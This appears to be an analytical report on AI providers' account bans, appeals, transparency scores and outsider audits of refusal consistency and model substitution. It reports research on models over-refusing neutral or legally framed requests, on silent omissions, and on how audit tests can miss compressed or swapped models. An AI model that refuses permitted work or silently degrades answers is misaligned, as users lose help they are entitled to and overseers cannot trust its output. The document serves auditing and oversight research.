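A vague violation category is especially unhelpful to a user whose API key has been stolen. *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag* says that the company used its account only for three small demonstrations on its website, and that it suspected someone had misused a leaked key. OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal. Its appeal instructions ask for the dates of any suspected unauthorised access, but a company that doesn't know when the offending requests arrived can't easily match them against its own records. Some users report getting even less information.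 In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, Sungat wrote that OpenAI never cited a specific violation.

Appeals can still succeed when the stated reason for a suspension is a broad category. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher did reverse engineering work (taking software apart to learn how it functions). Eleven days later, the company apologised, restored the account and told the researcher that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. In this case, the researcher seems to have known which activity was in dispute.

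More precise suspension notices from OpenAI could teach attackers what to change before they open their next account, but this risk is smaller than it is for messages about individual blocked requests. Someone testing a classifier can learn from hundreds of blocked requests on one account, whereas each suspension notice means losing an account, and sometimes a subscription and a verified identity as well. People with a large supply of cheap accounts might accept those losses.

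OpenAI could still give the date of the activity, the product and API key involved, and a short description such as "attempts to access a live server". In child-safety cases, the law or an investigation may require OpenAI to withhold more. But the date and the key would be enough for a company that suspects its key has leaked to check its logs, and a thief would learn almost nothing from them about how OpenAI detected the abuse.

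## What published enforcement figures show

OpenAI published no totals after its mistaken suspensions in June 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes figures on its Transparency Hub every six months, showing how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received, and how many bans it reversed on appeal.

Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturns for the first half of 2026. The table starts with the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans. The appeal rate is appeals divided by bans, and the overturn rate is the share of appeals that end in a reversal.

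| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but overturns rose about 25-fold. At the earlier overturn rate, the latest period's 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 overturns instead of 42,000. Anthropic rounds its totals, but not by enough to affect this comparison.

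The totals leave out every milder kind of enforcement, including refusals, fallbacks and warnings. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 was active in June, within the latest period, but the answers it weakened aren't counted. It is also unclear what counts as one ban. When about 70 employees of an agricultural company reportedly lost access together in April, Anthropic might have recorded 70 bans or one.

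### Why bans rose

Anthropic doesn't explain the increase on the page. Growth is an obvious possible explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, also roughly an eightfold rise. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, because one large business can pay more than thousands of subscribers, and a fake account on the free plan pays nothing.

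Fake accounts could explain much of the increase in bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, partly to reach customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts, and these networks replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. If 100 networks of 20,000 accounts each lost all their accounts five times in six months, that would produce 10 million bans, about the size of the whole increase.

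The appeal rate doesn't fit this explanation very well, though. Appeals rose to 398,000. If the extra bans had fallen only on fake accounts whose owners never appealed, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5% of bans. Either many of the newly banned accounts belonged to real people, or the resellers were appealing too. Resellers could have done so, since software can fill in an appeal form and a restored account saves a reseller from making a new one.

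Anthropic has also changed how it describes the grounds for a ban. Its report for the first half of 2025 mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy (Anthropic, 2025). The next report added its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported countries (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic began counting new kinds of ban then, the earlier and later totals aren't fully comparable. But the wider description was already in place when the total was 1.45 million, so it can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million.

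Anthropic told investors that it had expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The expansion took place in August and September 2026, too late to affect this total, though it could raise the next one.

The higher overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to grant appeals. A single faulty detector could also have caused a large batch of mistaken bans, which staff then reversed together. The three totals are consistent with all of these explanations, which have very different implications for someone who lost an account in May.

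### Between 42,000 and 1.2 million mistakes

It is easy to misread the overturn rate as an error rate and conclude that Anthropic gets one ban in ten wrong. It is just as easy to divide 42,000 by 11.4 million and conclude that it gets fewer than four in 1,000 wrong. Both calculations depend on a guess about the 11 million bans that nobody appealed. If *q* is the share of those bans that were mistakes, and if Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, then:

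wrongful bans = 42,000 + *q* × 11.0 million

Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts if all the unappealed bans were correct, and about 1.2 million if 10.6% of them were wrong, the same rate as among people who appealed. If only 1% were wrong, the total would be about 152,000, so even with a small error rate among unappealed bans, the uncorrected mistakes would outnumber the ones Anthropic corrected.

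Some people who are banned by mistake never appeal, so an estimate of zero mistakes among those who don't appeal is too low. An appeal takes effort, and the reply can take weeks. Someone who was only trying the free version might find it quicker to open an account with a competitor, and someone who expects a form rejection may not bother.

But 10.6% is probably too high. People who believe they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people who know they broke the rules, and the owner of 20,000 fraudulent accounts may replace them instead of appealing. *q* is likely to lie between the two values, but that still leaves a range of more than a million accounts.

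Some banned customers brought in substantial revenue. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers a longer period than the ban figures and doesn't show how many customers were involved, or how many of them Anthropic had misjudged. Anthropic produced this estimate for investors but has not published a similar one of how many bans were mistakes.

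The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right, and they aren't. Suppose 60,000 of the 398,000 people who appealed were innocent, and reviewers restored 36,000 of them along with 6,000 people who had broken the rules. Anthropic would report 42,000 overturns, and the published overturn rate would still be 10.6%, although 15% of the appeals deserved to succeed and 24,000 innocent people would have lost theirs. Reviewers can also knowingly restore someone who broke a rule, out of leniency, so even 42,000 isn't a firm minimum for the number of innocent people.

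Anthropic also doesn't specify how many of the 398,000 appeals it had decided by the end of June, and it has warned users that replies are slow. If 100,000 were still waiting, reviewers had granted 42,000 of 298,000 decided appeals, or 14%. Some of the overturns may concern bans from 2025. If Anthropic restores accounts without waiting for appeals, as OpenAI did after its June mistake, those corrections might not appear among the overturns.

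Ordinary users probably care most about their own chance of being banned by mistake, which they couldn't calculate from even an exact count of wrongful bans. If there were 100,000 wrongful bans, they would make up about 0.9% of all bans, but if Claude had 50 million innocent account holders, only 0.2% of them would have lost an account. To calculate the second percentage, outsiders would need to know how many accounts were in use, and Anthropic doesn't give that number alongside its ban totals.

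### What other companies publish

AI companies publish several kinds of report that can look like enforcement figures. One kind, the threat report, describes selected cases, such as a spying campaign that the company shut down. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all published them. Threat reports are useful to security staff, but the company picks the cases and has no reason to include one in which it banned the wrong person.

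Child-safety figures are more systematic. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. The page gives no category for the other 254. In the previous half-year, Anthropic counted 5,005 "pieces of content" instead of reports, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Child abuse can't account for many of the bans, because even if every report had led Anthropic to ban a different account, that would be about 0.13% of the total.

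Companies also count how often governments ask for users' data. These figures matter for privacy, but they don't measure enforcement of the company's own rules.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of what companies disclose about enforcement. The researchers scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had made public. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports on themselves. Anthropic and xAI didn't, so the researchers searched for their public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its scores.

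Five of the questions concern the usage policy. Two cover who may use the model and for what, and all 13 companies passed both. The other three cover how the company enforces the policy, whether it publishes enforcement statistics, and whether its policies vary by region. Because every company passed the first two, a company's total limits how many of the other three it could have passed.

| Company | Usage-policy questions passed | What this implies about enforcement |
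|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 of 5 | Disclosed both its methods and some statistics |
| Google | 4 of 5 | Disclosed at least one of the two |
| OpenAI | 3 of 5 | Disclosed at most one of the two |
| xAI | 3 of 5 | Disclosed at most one of the two |
| Meta | 2 of 5 | Disclosed neither |
| Microsoft | Not scored | Declined to take part |

Anthropic was the only one of the 13 companies to pass all five. Meta did worst, which is odd because it has long experience with this kind of reporting. Wan and colleagues even link to Meta's regular report on its social media rules as an example of such disclosure. But Meta hadn't disclosed enough about enforcement for its Llama 4 model to earn a point.

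A company could now pass all five questions in this part of the index without ever telling a banned user which rule she broke. This part used to cover whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and whether users can appeal, but Wan and colleagues dropped both topics. A company can also pass the question about statistics by publishing some, even if nobody could use them to judge how accurately it enforces its rules.

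The scores describe 2025, and some companies may have improved since. The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues see this as a decline in transparency, but 55 of the questions were new and some of the old ones were stricter, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. In 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 providers on four practices, including reporting incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

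### Figures that would allow a judgement

A breakdown by rule would help most people more than any other addition. Suppose 350,000 of Anthropic's appeals concerned fake accounts and unsupported countries, and 7% succeeded, while the other 48,000 concerned cybersecurity, and 36% succeeded. The overall overturn rate would be roughly the published 10.6%, but the developer who tested her own server would want to know that more than a third of cybersecurity appeals succeed. Anthropic's managers would also have good reason to look at the classifier for that rule.

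It would also help to know how many bans software imposes without human review. Anthropic averaged about 63,000 bans a day in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 1,300 people working eight-hour shifts every day. It therefore seems very likely that software decides most bans, or that people approve them in batches or at a glance. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which summarizes a report that EU law requires for parts of Claude.ai, covers automated detection but not whether a person confirms each ban.

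A single figure for "automated" bans could mislead, because human review can amount to a glance. A company could instead report how many bans a person examined individually before they took effect, how many a person examined only on appeal, and how many nobody examined.

The time an appeal takes matters because a correct reversal can come too late. A user who waits two months to get her account back may have missed a deadline or moved her business elsewhere. An average alone doesn't show the longest waits, so a company should publish the typical wait, the wait for the slowest tenth of appeals, and the number of appeals still undecided.

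To estimate *q*, the error rate among people who never appealed, the company has to re-review a random sample, because none of these figures would reveal it. Suppose Anthropic picked 2,000 unappealed bans at random and experienced reviewers judged that 20 were mistakes. The estimate would be 1%, and allowing for sampling error, the true figure would probably lie between about 0.6% and 1.5%. Adding the 42,000 overturns gives a total of roughly 110,000 to 210,000 wrongful bans, a far narrower range than 42,000 to 1.2 million. At ten minutes per case, the review would take one person about eight weeks.

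If cybersecurity accounted for 0.2% of bans, a sample of 2,000 would contain about four such cases, too few to draw conclusions from, so the company should sample bans under each major rule separately. Reviewers should form their own view before learning why an account was banned, or they may just agree with the first decision. A reviewer who reads a developer's request to attack a server can't see the contract that permitted it, so the results should include a category for cases that nobody can decide without hearing from the user.

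### Would more detail help abusers?

A company could object that these figures would also help the people it is trying to stop. For example, if Anthropic reported banning very few accounts for distillation, a reseller might conclude that Anthropic's detection was weak.

A reseller running 20,000 accounts, however, can already see how many Anthropic closes each week and which behaviour seems to get them closed. A six-monthly total that combines those accounts with everyone else's would add little. A published overturn rate might encourage abusers to file more appeals, but Anthropic already publishes that figure.

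Publishing exact figures is riskier for rare and dangerous offences. If a company reported exactly three bans for attempts to make a biological weapon, a group that had lost three accounts might infer that its fourth had escaped notice. Companies can address this by reporting ranges and delaying publication. Anthropic already does both for demands under US national security law. It reported receiving between 0 and 99 in 2024 and published the range only after a year.

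Companies have good reason not to publish the share of violations they miss under each rule, because it would point abusers towards the weakest safeguard. Publishing the share of bans that hit innocent people wouldn't help abusers in this way. An attacker who learned that 5% of cybersecurity bans were mistakes, for example, still wouldn't know how to avoid a ban.

Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in how companies protect their models from theft. Companies had worried that describing these protections would make theft easier, yet eight of the 13 published enough to pass the question about them. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues judged that publishing this level of detail reduced security little, if at all.

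Commercial risk may be the bigger obstacle. A company that admits to 150,000 wrongful bans will look worse in the news than a competitor that has never counted its own. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid very low transparency scores but have little to gain from very high ones. Anthropic already publishes more ban figures than it needs to avoid last place, and this has given critics numbers they can't get for most of its rivals.

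## How outsiders test whether enforcement is consistent

Outsiders can test whether a company treats two similar requests the same way by sending both and comparing the responses. Ban totals can't provide this information.

Enforcement is consistent when a company treats like cases alike. If the developer who wants to test her server gets a refusal, a colleague with the same standing should get one too. The developer should also get the same result if she rewords the request, writes it in French, sends it a month later, or uses the API instead of the app. Some differences in treatment are fair. OpenAI and Anthropic openly give verified security professionals more help, so a verified user and an unverified one aren't like cases. A company may also change a rule if it tells people. Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a model that refused every request would be consistent.

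### The same prompts on different dates

Dai, Lurie and colleagues tested consistency over time in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, 20 of them known to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. About every two weeks in summer 2025, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 (after its release) and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each page, and counted the explicit refusals. They also gave DeepSeek the pages in Chinese. Wikipedia's text is neutral in tone and free to copy, so refusals should be rare.

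| System | Refused, all pages | Refused, Chinese sensitive topics | Pages refused on some dates but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 0.10% |

DeepSeek was the most consistent of these systems and the one that most clearly censored a subject. GPT-4.1 was much less predictable. Between 18 August and 1 September, its refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against distributors of abortion medication. OpenAI had announced no change on either subject.

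These percentages are based on small counts; GPT-5's 20% was two pages. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards, so Dai and colleagues sent it several prompts another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the task without saying so the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs.

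The last result shows the danger of testing only once. A model that refuses to repeat a page 75% of the time will repeat it in one run out of four. Single runs on two dates will therefore disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) even if nothing has changed, and an observer could mistake the disagreement for a new policy. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals about abortion probably did increase. Their reruns are good evidence of how GPT-4.1 behaved in September, but nobody had run the same prompts 100 times in August for comparison. The finding about Israel is weaker because it rests on one run of each page per date.

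The models' own explanations didn't establish why they refused. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

The study's refusal rates also exclude responses that failed to carry out a request without explicitly refusing it. Asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced text calling the island an "inalienable part of China". Other models agreed to repeat a page but stopped partway through. Dai and colleagues examined such cases separately because finding them meant reading hundreds of responses by hand. A company that replaces refusals with undisclosed omissions will therefore look more permissive in this kind of study, and GPT-5's low rate may partly reflect that.

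Cost also limits the method. Running the prompts weekly for a year on these three models would cost about $11,000 to $14,000 in API fees. Repeating each prompt 100 times would raise that to more than $1 million.

### Changing one detail of a prompt

A paired test sends two versions of a request that differ in one respect, such as who the user claims to be. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two models whose weights anyone can download, using 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others he gave no identity but wrote in African American or Singaporean English. Refusals increased when the user said he was Black and fell almost to zero when he wrote in either dialect.

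The prompts that state an identity differ by only one word, so they make a clean comparison. The dialect prompts also drop the job title and sound more casual, so dialect may not be the whole cause. Haq and Saldías ran both models on their own machines, so they measured what the models had learned in training, without any company's classifiers or account checks.

A user's stated politics can also affect how often a model refuses. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the open model Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of the questions from simulated users with conservative profiles, 1.6 times its rate for liberal ones. That gap was 13 percentage points, and the gap between racial groups was 17.

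The evidence is mixed on whether models refuse more often in English than in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Google's Gemini refused none in either. Most of the English refusals involved race or ethnicity, which suggests that particular English words triggered them, although outsiders can't inspect the mechanism. But in *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, eight of GPT-4o's 400 answers in Zulu were refusals, compared with six of 400 in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two questions out of 3,600.

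Context that might be expected to reduce a model's refusals can increase them. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), researchers put text about a supreme court before prompts from a standard test of excessive refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for prompts on violence rose from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. Another open model, Qwen 3, still refused almost nothing. A developer who adds a paragraph about her legal authority to test a server can't assume that it will make a refusal less likely.

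### How well a model tells cases apart

Treating similar requests alike is useful only if the system can also recognise when requests differ. To test this, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts for *RefusalBench*. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task but name different targets. In one set, the user wants a molecule that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates. The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, and three other AI models classified the answers.

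Outright refusals ranged from 0.1% for one model to 94.6% for another. A biologist's choice of provider can therefore decide whether she gets an answer, but this spread doesn't make any one company inconsistent, because the companies have different rules. Anthropic's models had about 21 times the odds of refusing, but this estimate is rough. The plausible range was about 6 to 78 once the researchers allowed for similarities among answers from the same model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code, so Weidener and colleagues attribute the pattern to Anthropic's API system rather than the models' case-by-case reasoning. This would be consistent with a separate classifier.

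A refusal rate is a poor measure of judgement. A model that refuses 95% of the dangerous prompts and 95% of the harmless ones isn't distinguishing between them at all. Weidener and colleagues used a score called Youden's *J*, which here is roughly the refusal rate for risky prompts minus the rate for harmless ones:

*J* = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that doesn't distinguish risky prompts from others scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at catching the risky prompts.

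Half of the 18 leading models also gave hedged, partial help with some of the riskiest prompts. A count of refusals leaves out these answers, and users may have trouble telling whether an answer is partial because of deliberate caution or because the model lacked more information.

### How many prompts a fair comparison needs

Small differences in refusal rates need large samples. Suppose a tester suspects that a service refuses 10% of one group's requests and 15% of another's. She accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of prompts she needs in each group is about:

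*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% target. With rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives about 680 prompts per group. With rates of 1% and 1.5%, which are closer to those for Wikipedia pages, it gives about 7,700.

Sending both versions of every prompt can reduce the number of tests needed. The tester then learns about the difference only from pairs with different outcomes. If 7% of pairs get a refusal only in the second version and 2% only in the first, about 280 pairs would be enough to detect the same five-point gap.

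These calculations assume different prompts, because if she sent one prompt 680 times, she would learn only about that prompt. They also assume a single comparison. If she checked all 52 of Dai and colleagues' topic categories, she should expect two or three false alarms per round, even if nothing had changed.

Testing can also affect the results, because OpenAI's checks and refusals can become stricter for accounts it has flagged. If a tester sends 680 requests about hacking for one group and then 680 for the other, the second batch may get more refusals because the first got the account flagged. Mixing the two versions in random order prevents this error, but later responses may still show how the service treats a suspicious account.

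For the same reason, a made-up biography can't fully stand in for a real user. The sentence "I'm a nurse" doesn't reproduce two years of account history. To test the effect of history, outsiders need several accounts with different pasts, and OpenAI's limits on shared devices and payment cards make this harder.

### Checking which model answered

Unlike a refusal, a switch to another model isn't visible to users, so researchers check for one with a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, she can pool the answers, split them randomly into two groups, and measure again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the answers probably came from different sources.

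*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. A trusted copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. The tester scores every answer by how unlikely its words are according to the trusted copy, then ranks the service's answer against the other 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. When the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 100 prompts should put about ten ranks in each tenth of the range. Ranks that bunch together suggest a different model.

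The test was better at detecting hidden instructions than compression. Zhu and colleagues scored it by how often it detected a change, averaged over every possible share of substituted answers. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when a hidden instruction told the model to ignore its safety rules. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which saves memory but loses some quality, it scored between 0.39 and 0.64. For the milder 8-bit compression, it scored 0.13 or less, so a host could probably compress a model slightly without being caught.

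An honest host can also fail a test like this, because companies often add their own system prompts, which alter the wording of answers without changing the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring the wording and recording which tool a model picks. For example, a tester might ask the model to schedule a meeting and offer it several calendar tools that do the same job. Models have stable preferences among such tools. With 20 of these choices, each repeated 50 times, the test told apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 models.

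They then added harmless system prompts to unchanged models. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 trials (7%), the rank test in 8 (53%), and an older test that compares text character by character in 10 (67%). For three of five models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to cause this error in the older test.

A dishonest host might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) for this case. The trusted copy reads each answer and calculates how surprising every token is, given the text before it. For a whole answer, the score is:

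*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The tester first adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, so that the scores average near zero. This removes most differences that affect the whole batch, such as those caused by an honest host's settings. She then counts the answers that still score above 3. An unusually high count suggests that another model wrote some of the answers.

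With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in API fees, API-TAIL raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But it never detected the substitute in one set-up, where an older Qwen model ran on its developer's own platform. Even when that model wrote a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

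Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate how much traffic a host has diverted to another model. Their test, IRIS, uses prompts for random numbers or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. It detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time on pairs of models that it could distinguish well. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model, which the researchers attribute to compression and other technical differences. A failed test therefore shows that something differs, but a customer would need more evidence before accusing anyone of fraud.

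### Why these tests seldom reach closed models

Almost all of these tests need a trusted copy of the advertised model. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model, but only OpenAI can be sure that it has a genuine copy of GPT-6 Astra. A tester can use a company's official API as the reference for checking a reseller. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, and all nine passed. The same comparison can't show whether OpenAI's own API serves the model that OpenAI advertises.

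Without a reference, a tester could compare two accounts, or one account on two dates. If the results differed, she wouldn't know which came from the genuine model. If the company had weakened the model in both cases, she might find no difference.

An auditor could check whether a company is serving the model it advertises if the company let the auditor prepare its models in advance. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the auditor train a small add-on for each model to make it favour a secret set of words in the reasoning summaries that users see. The auditor could later check a summary for those words without access to the company's servers. However, the check would not detect a company that used the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

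Even with a trusted copy, these methods are better at finding hosts that cut costs than at finding hidden enforcement. A request to schedule a meeting, for example, is unlikely to trigger a safety router. In trials, AgentProv also failed to detect a host that used GPT-4o-mini for half of its supposed GPT-4o answers, and safety routing may affect a far smaller share.

A test that tolerates system prompts may also miss hidden degradation. AgentProv and API-TAIL both try to treat added instructions as harmless variation, so that honest hosts aren't flagged for their system prompts. But adding instructions is one way to weaken an answer on purpose, and Anthropic listed it among the possible methods for Claude Fable 5.

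### Rare and hidden interventions

At the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, a tester who sent 10,000 independent requests resembling ordinary traffic would have had this chance of meeting it at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 95%

She could expect about three weakened answers, none of them marked. If a reviewer recognised every weakened answer but also mistook 1% of normal ones for weakened, the reviewer would flag about 103 answers, of which 100 would be normal.

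Outsiders could not realistically detect a safeguard that acts so rarely by comparing average scores. In the earlier example of a model that solves 80% of tasks at full strength and 50% when weakened, a safeguard acting on 0.03% of tasks would lower the overall score only to 79.991%. By the sample-size formula above, detecting that difference would take about 310 million tasks in each group.

The tester would do far better to concentrate on the subject that triggers the safeguard. If every task in one group triggered it and none in the other did, she could tell a rate of 80% from one of 50% with about 36 tasks per group. Anthropic's system card was useful to testers because it named that subject.

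She would still need a fair comparison group. She could reword the tasks so that they no longer triggered the safeguard, but the new wording might make them easier or harder. She also couldn't confirm that the rewording had worked, because the safeguard gave no sign of whether it had been triggered.

### Auditing the documents

Outsiders can also check whether companies publish enough for anyone to follow changes in their systems. In August 2026, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies on 29 questions about model versions, release notes, safety evaluations and similar records. A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that alters its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed, such as a new model, a stricter classifier or a different routing rule.

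The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence for each score. A low score means that outsiders couldn't find the information, but it doesn't prove that a company was hiding changes.

None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the company's published safety evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while developers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't connect the two. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version that developers could call, but customers still had to trust that the same weights, system prompt and classifiers were in use.

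A company can change a model many times without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine companies marked safety-related changes in their release notes, which helps explain why Dai and colleagues could only guess at the cause of the abortion refusals. Differences between products are also hard to trace. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version of a model the chatbot was using.

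Abraham and Bucknall also wrote that no company in their sample discloses routing in its API responses, which is too broad. Anthropic's API labels fallback answers, and the log that exposed the Codex rerouting came from OpenAI's own service. Many of the scorecard's sources date from May 2026, before Fable 5 brought Anthropic's labels to wide attention, so the statement may have been fair to Anthropic at the time. Still, the companies write these labels themselves, and outsiders can't verify them.

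Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a changed version gets a new code. A tester can record the code and test the same version again later.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a company must disclose a change. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Changing a component, such as a classifier, system prompt or routing policy, would require a public log entry within a fixed time. This last rule would be the most useful for enforcement, because a company could log "cybersecurity classifier made stricter" without revealing the classifier's threshold. The numerical limits for the rules have not been set, and a company could tune its system to barely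 pass any fixed test. They suggest changing the test questions regularly, which would reduce that problem but not remove it.

### Learning from complaints

User complaints have revealed practices such as ChatGPT's safety routing and the Codex rerouting, which a general refusal test would not have looked for. People doing real work send a far wider range of requests than any researcher could write.

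Complaints are a much worse guide to how often something happens. Suppose a service wrongly blocks 100 programmers and 100 novelists, and 20 of the programmers and two of the novelists post about it. A reader might conclude that the service wrongly blocks programmers ten times as often, when the only difference is how many complained. Programmers are also more likely to have logs, and they know which forums to use.

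Complaints also give a distorted picture because people complain only about enforcement they notice. A company that becomes more honest about its enforcement could therefore receive more complaints than one that conceals everything. Users can blame the wrong cause too, as many did in July 2026 when they thought Fable 5 itself had become less capable.

Researchers can reduce the bias by recruiting users before anything goes wrong and asking them to record all their requests for a month, including the ones that worked. They could then calculate how often requests fail instead of only counting incidents. Volunteers still wouldn't be typical of all users, and many people would decline to share private conversations. Complaints remain a good source of cases to test, especially when they include the date, the product, the exact request and the model named in the response.

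### When the tester is suspended

A researcher testing a safeguard can look the same as an attacker to a company's detection systems, because both send many similar requests, vary the wording and concentrate on forbidden subjects. A doctoral student in language-model security reported losing an OpenAI account, as the section on suspensions described. A ban also interrupts the series of measurements in a long-term study.

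Contracts add to the risk. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that could discourage independent testing. Cohere explicitly prohibited benchmarking, or measuring a model's performance on a standard set of tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader bans on using their services to compete with them, which a company might apply to a tester. Many researchers publish studies of refusals without trouble, and a university study is hardly a competing product, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against one. Some studies may therefore never start, and outsiders can't tell how many.

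Abraham and Bucknall recommend protecting this work with a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. It would cover good-faith testing for research, auditing or public oversight. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim, and notify the company within a set period.

Some of these conditions could cause problems. A ban on commercial aims might exclude TokenRhythm, the company behind API-TAIL, and the professional testers whose benchmark scores many customers rely on. Requiring testers to notify a company before a test would also let it treat their accounts more generously than everyone else's. Notifying the company after the test but before publication avoids this and still gives it time to fix a dangerous flaw.

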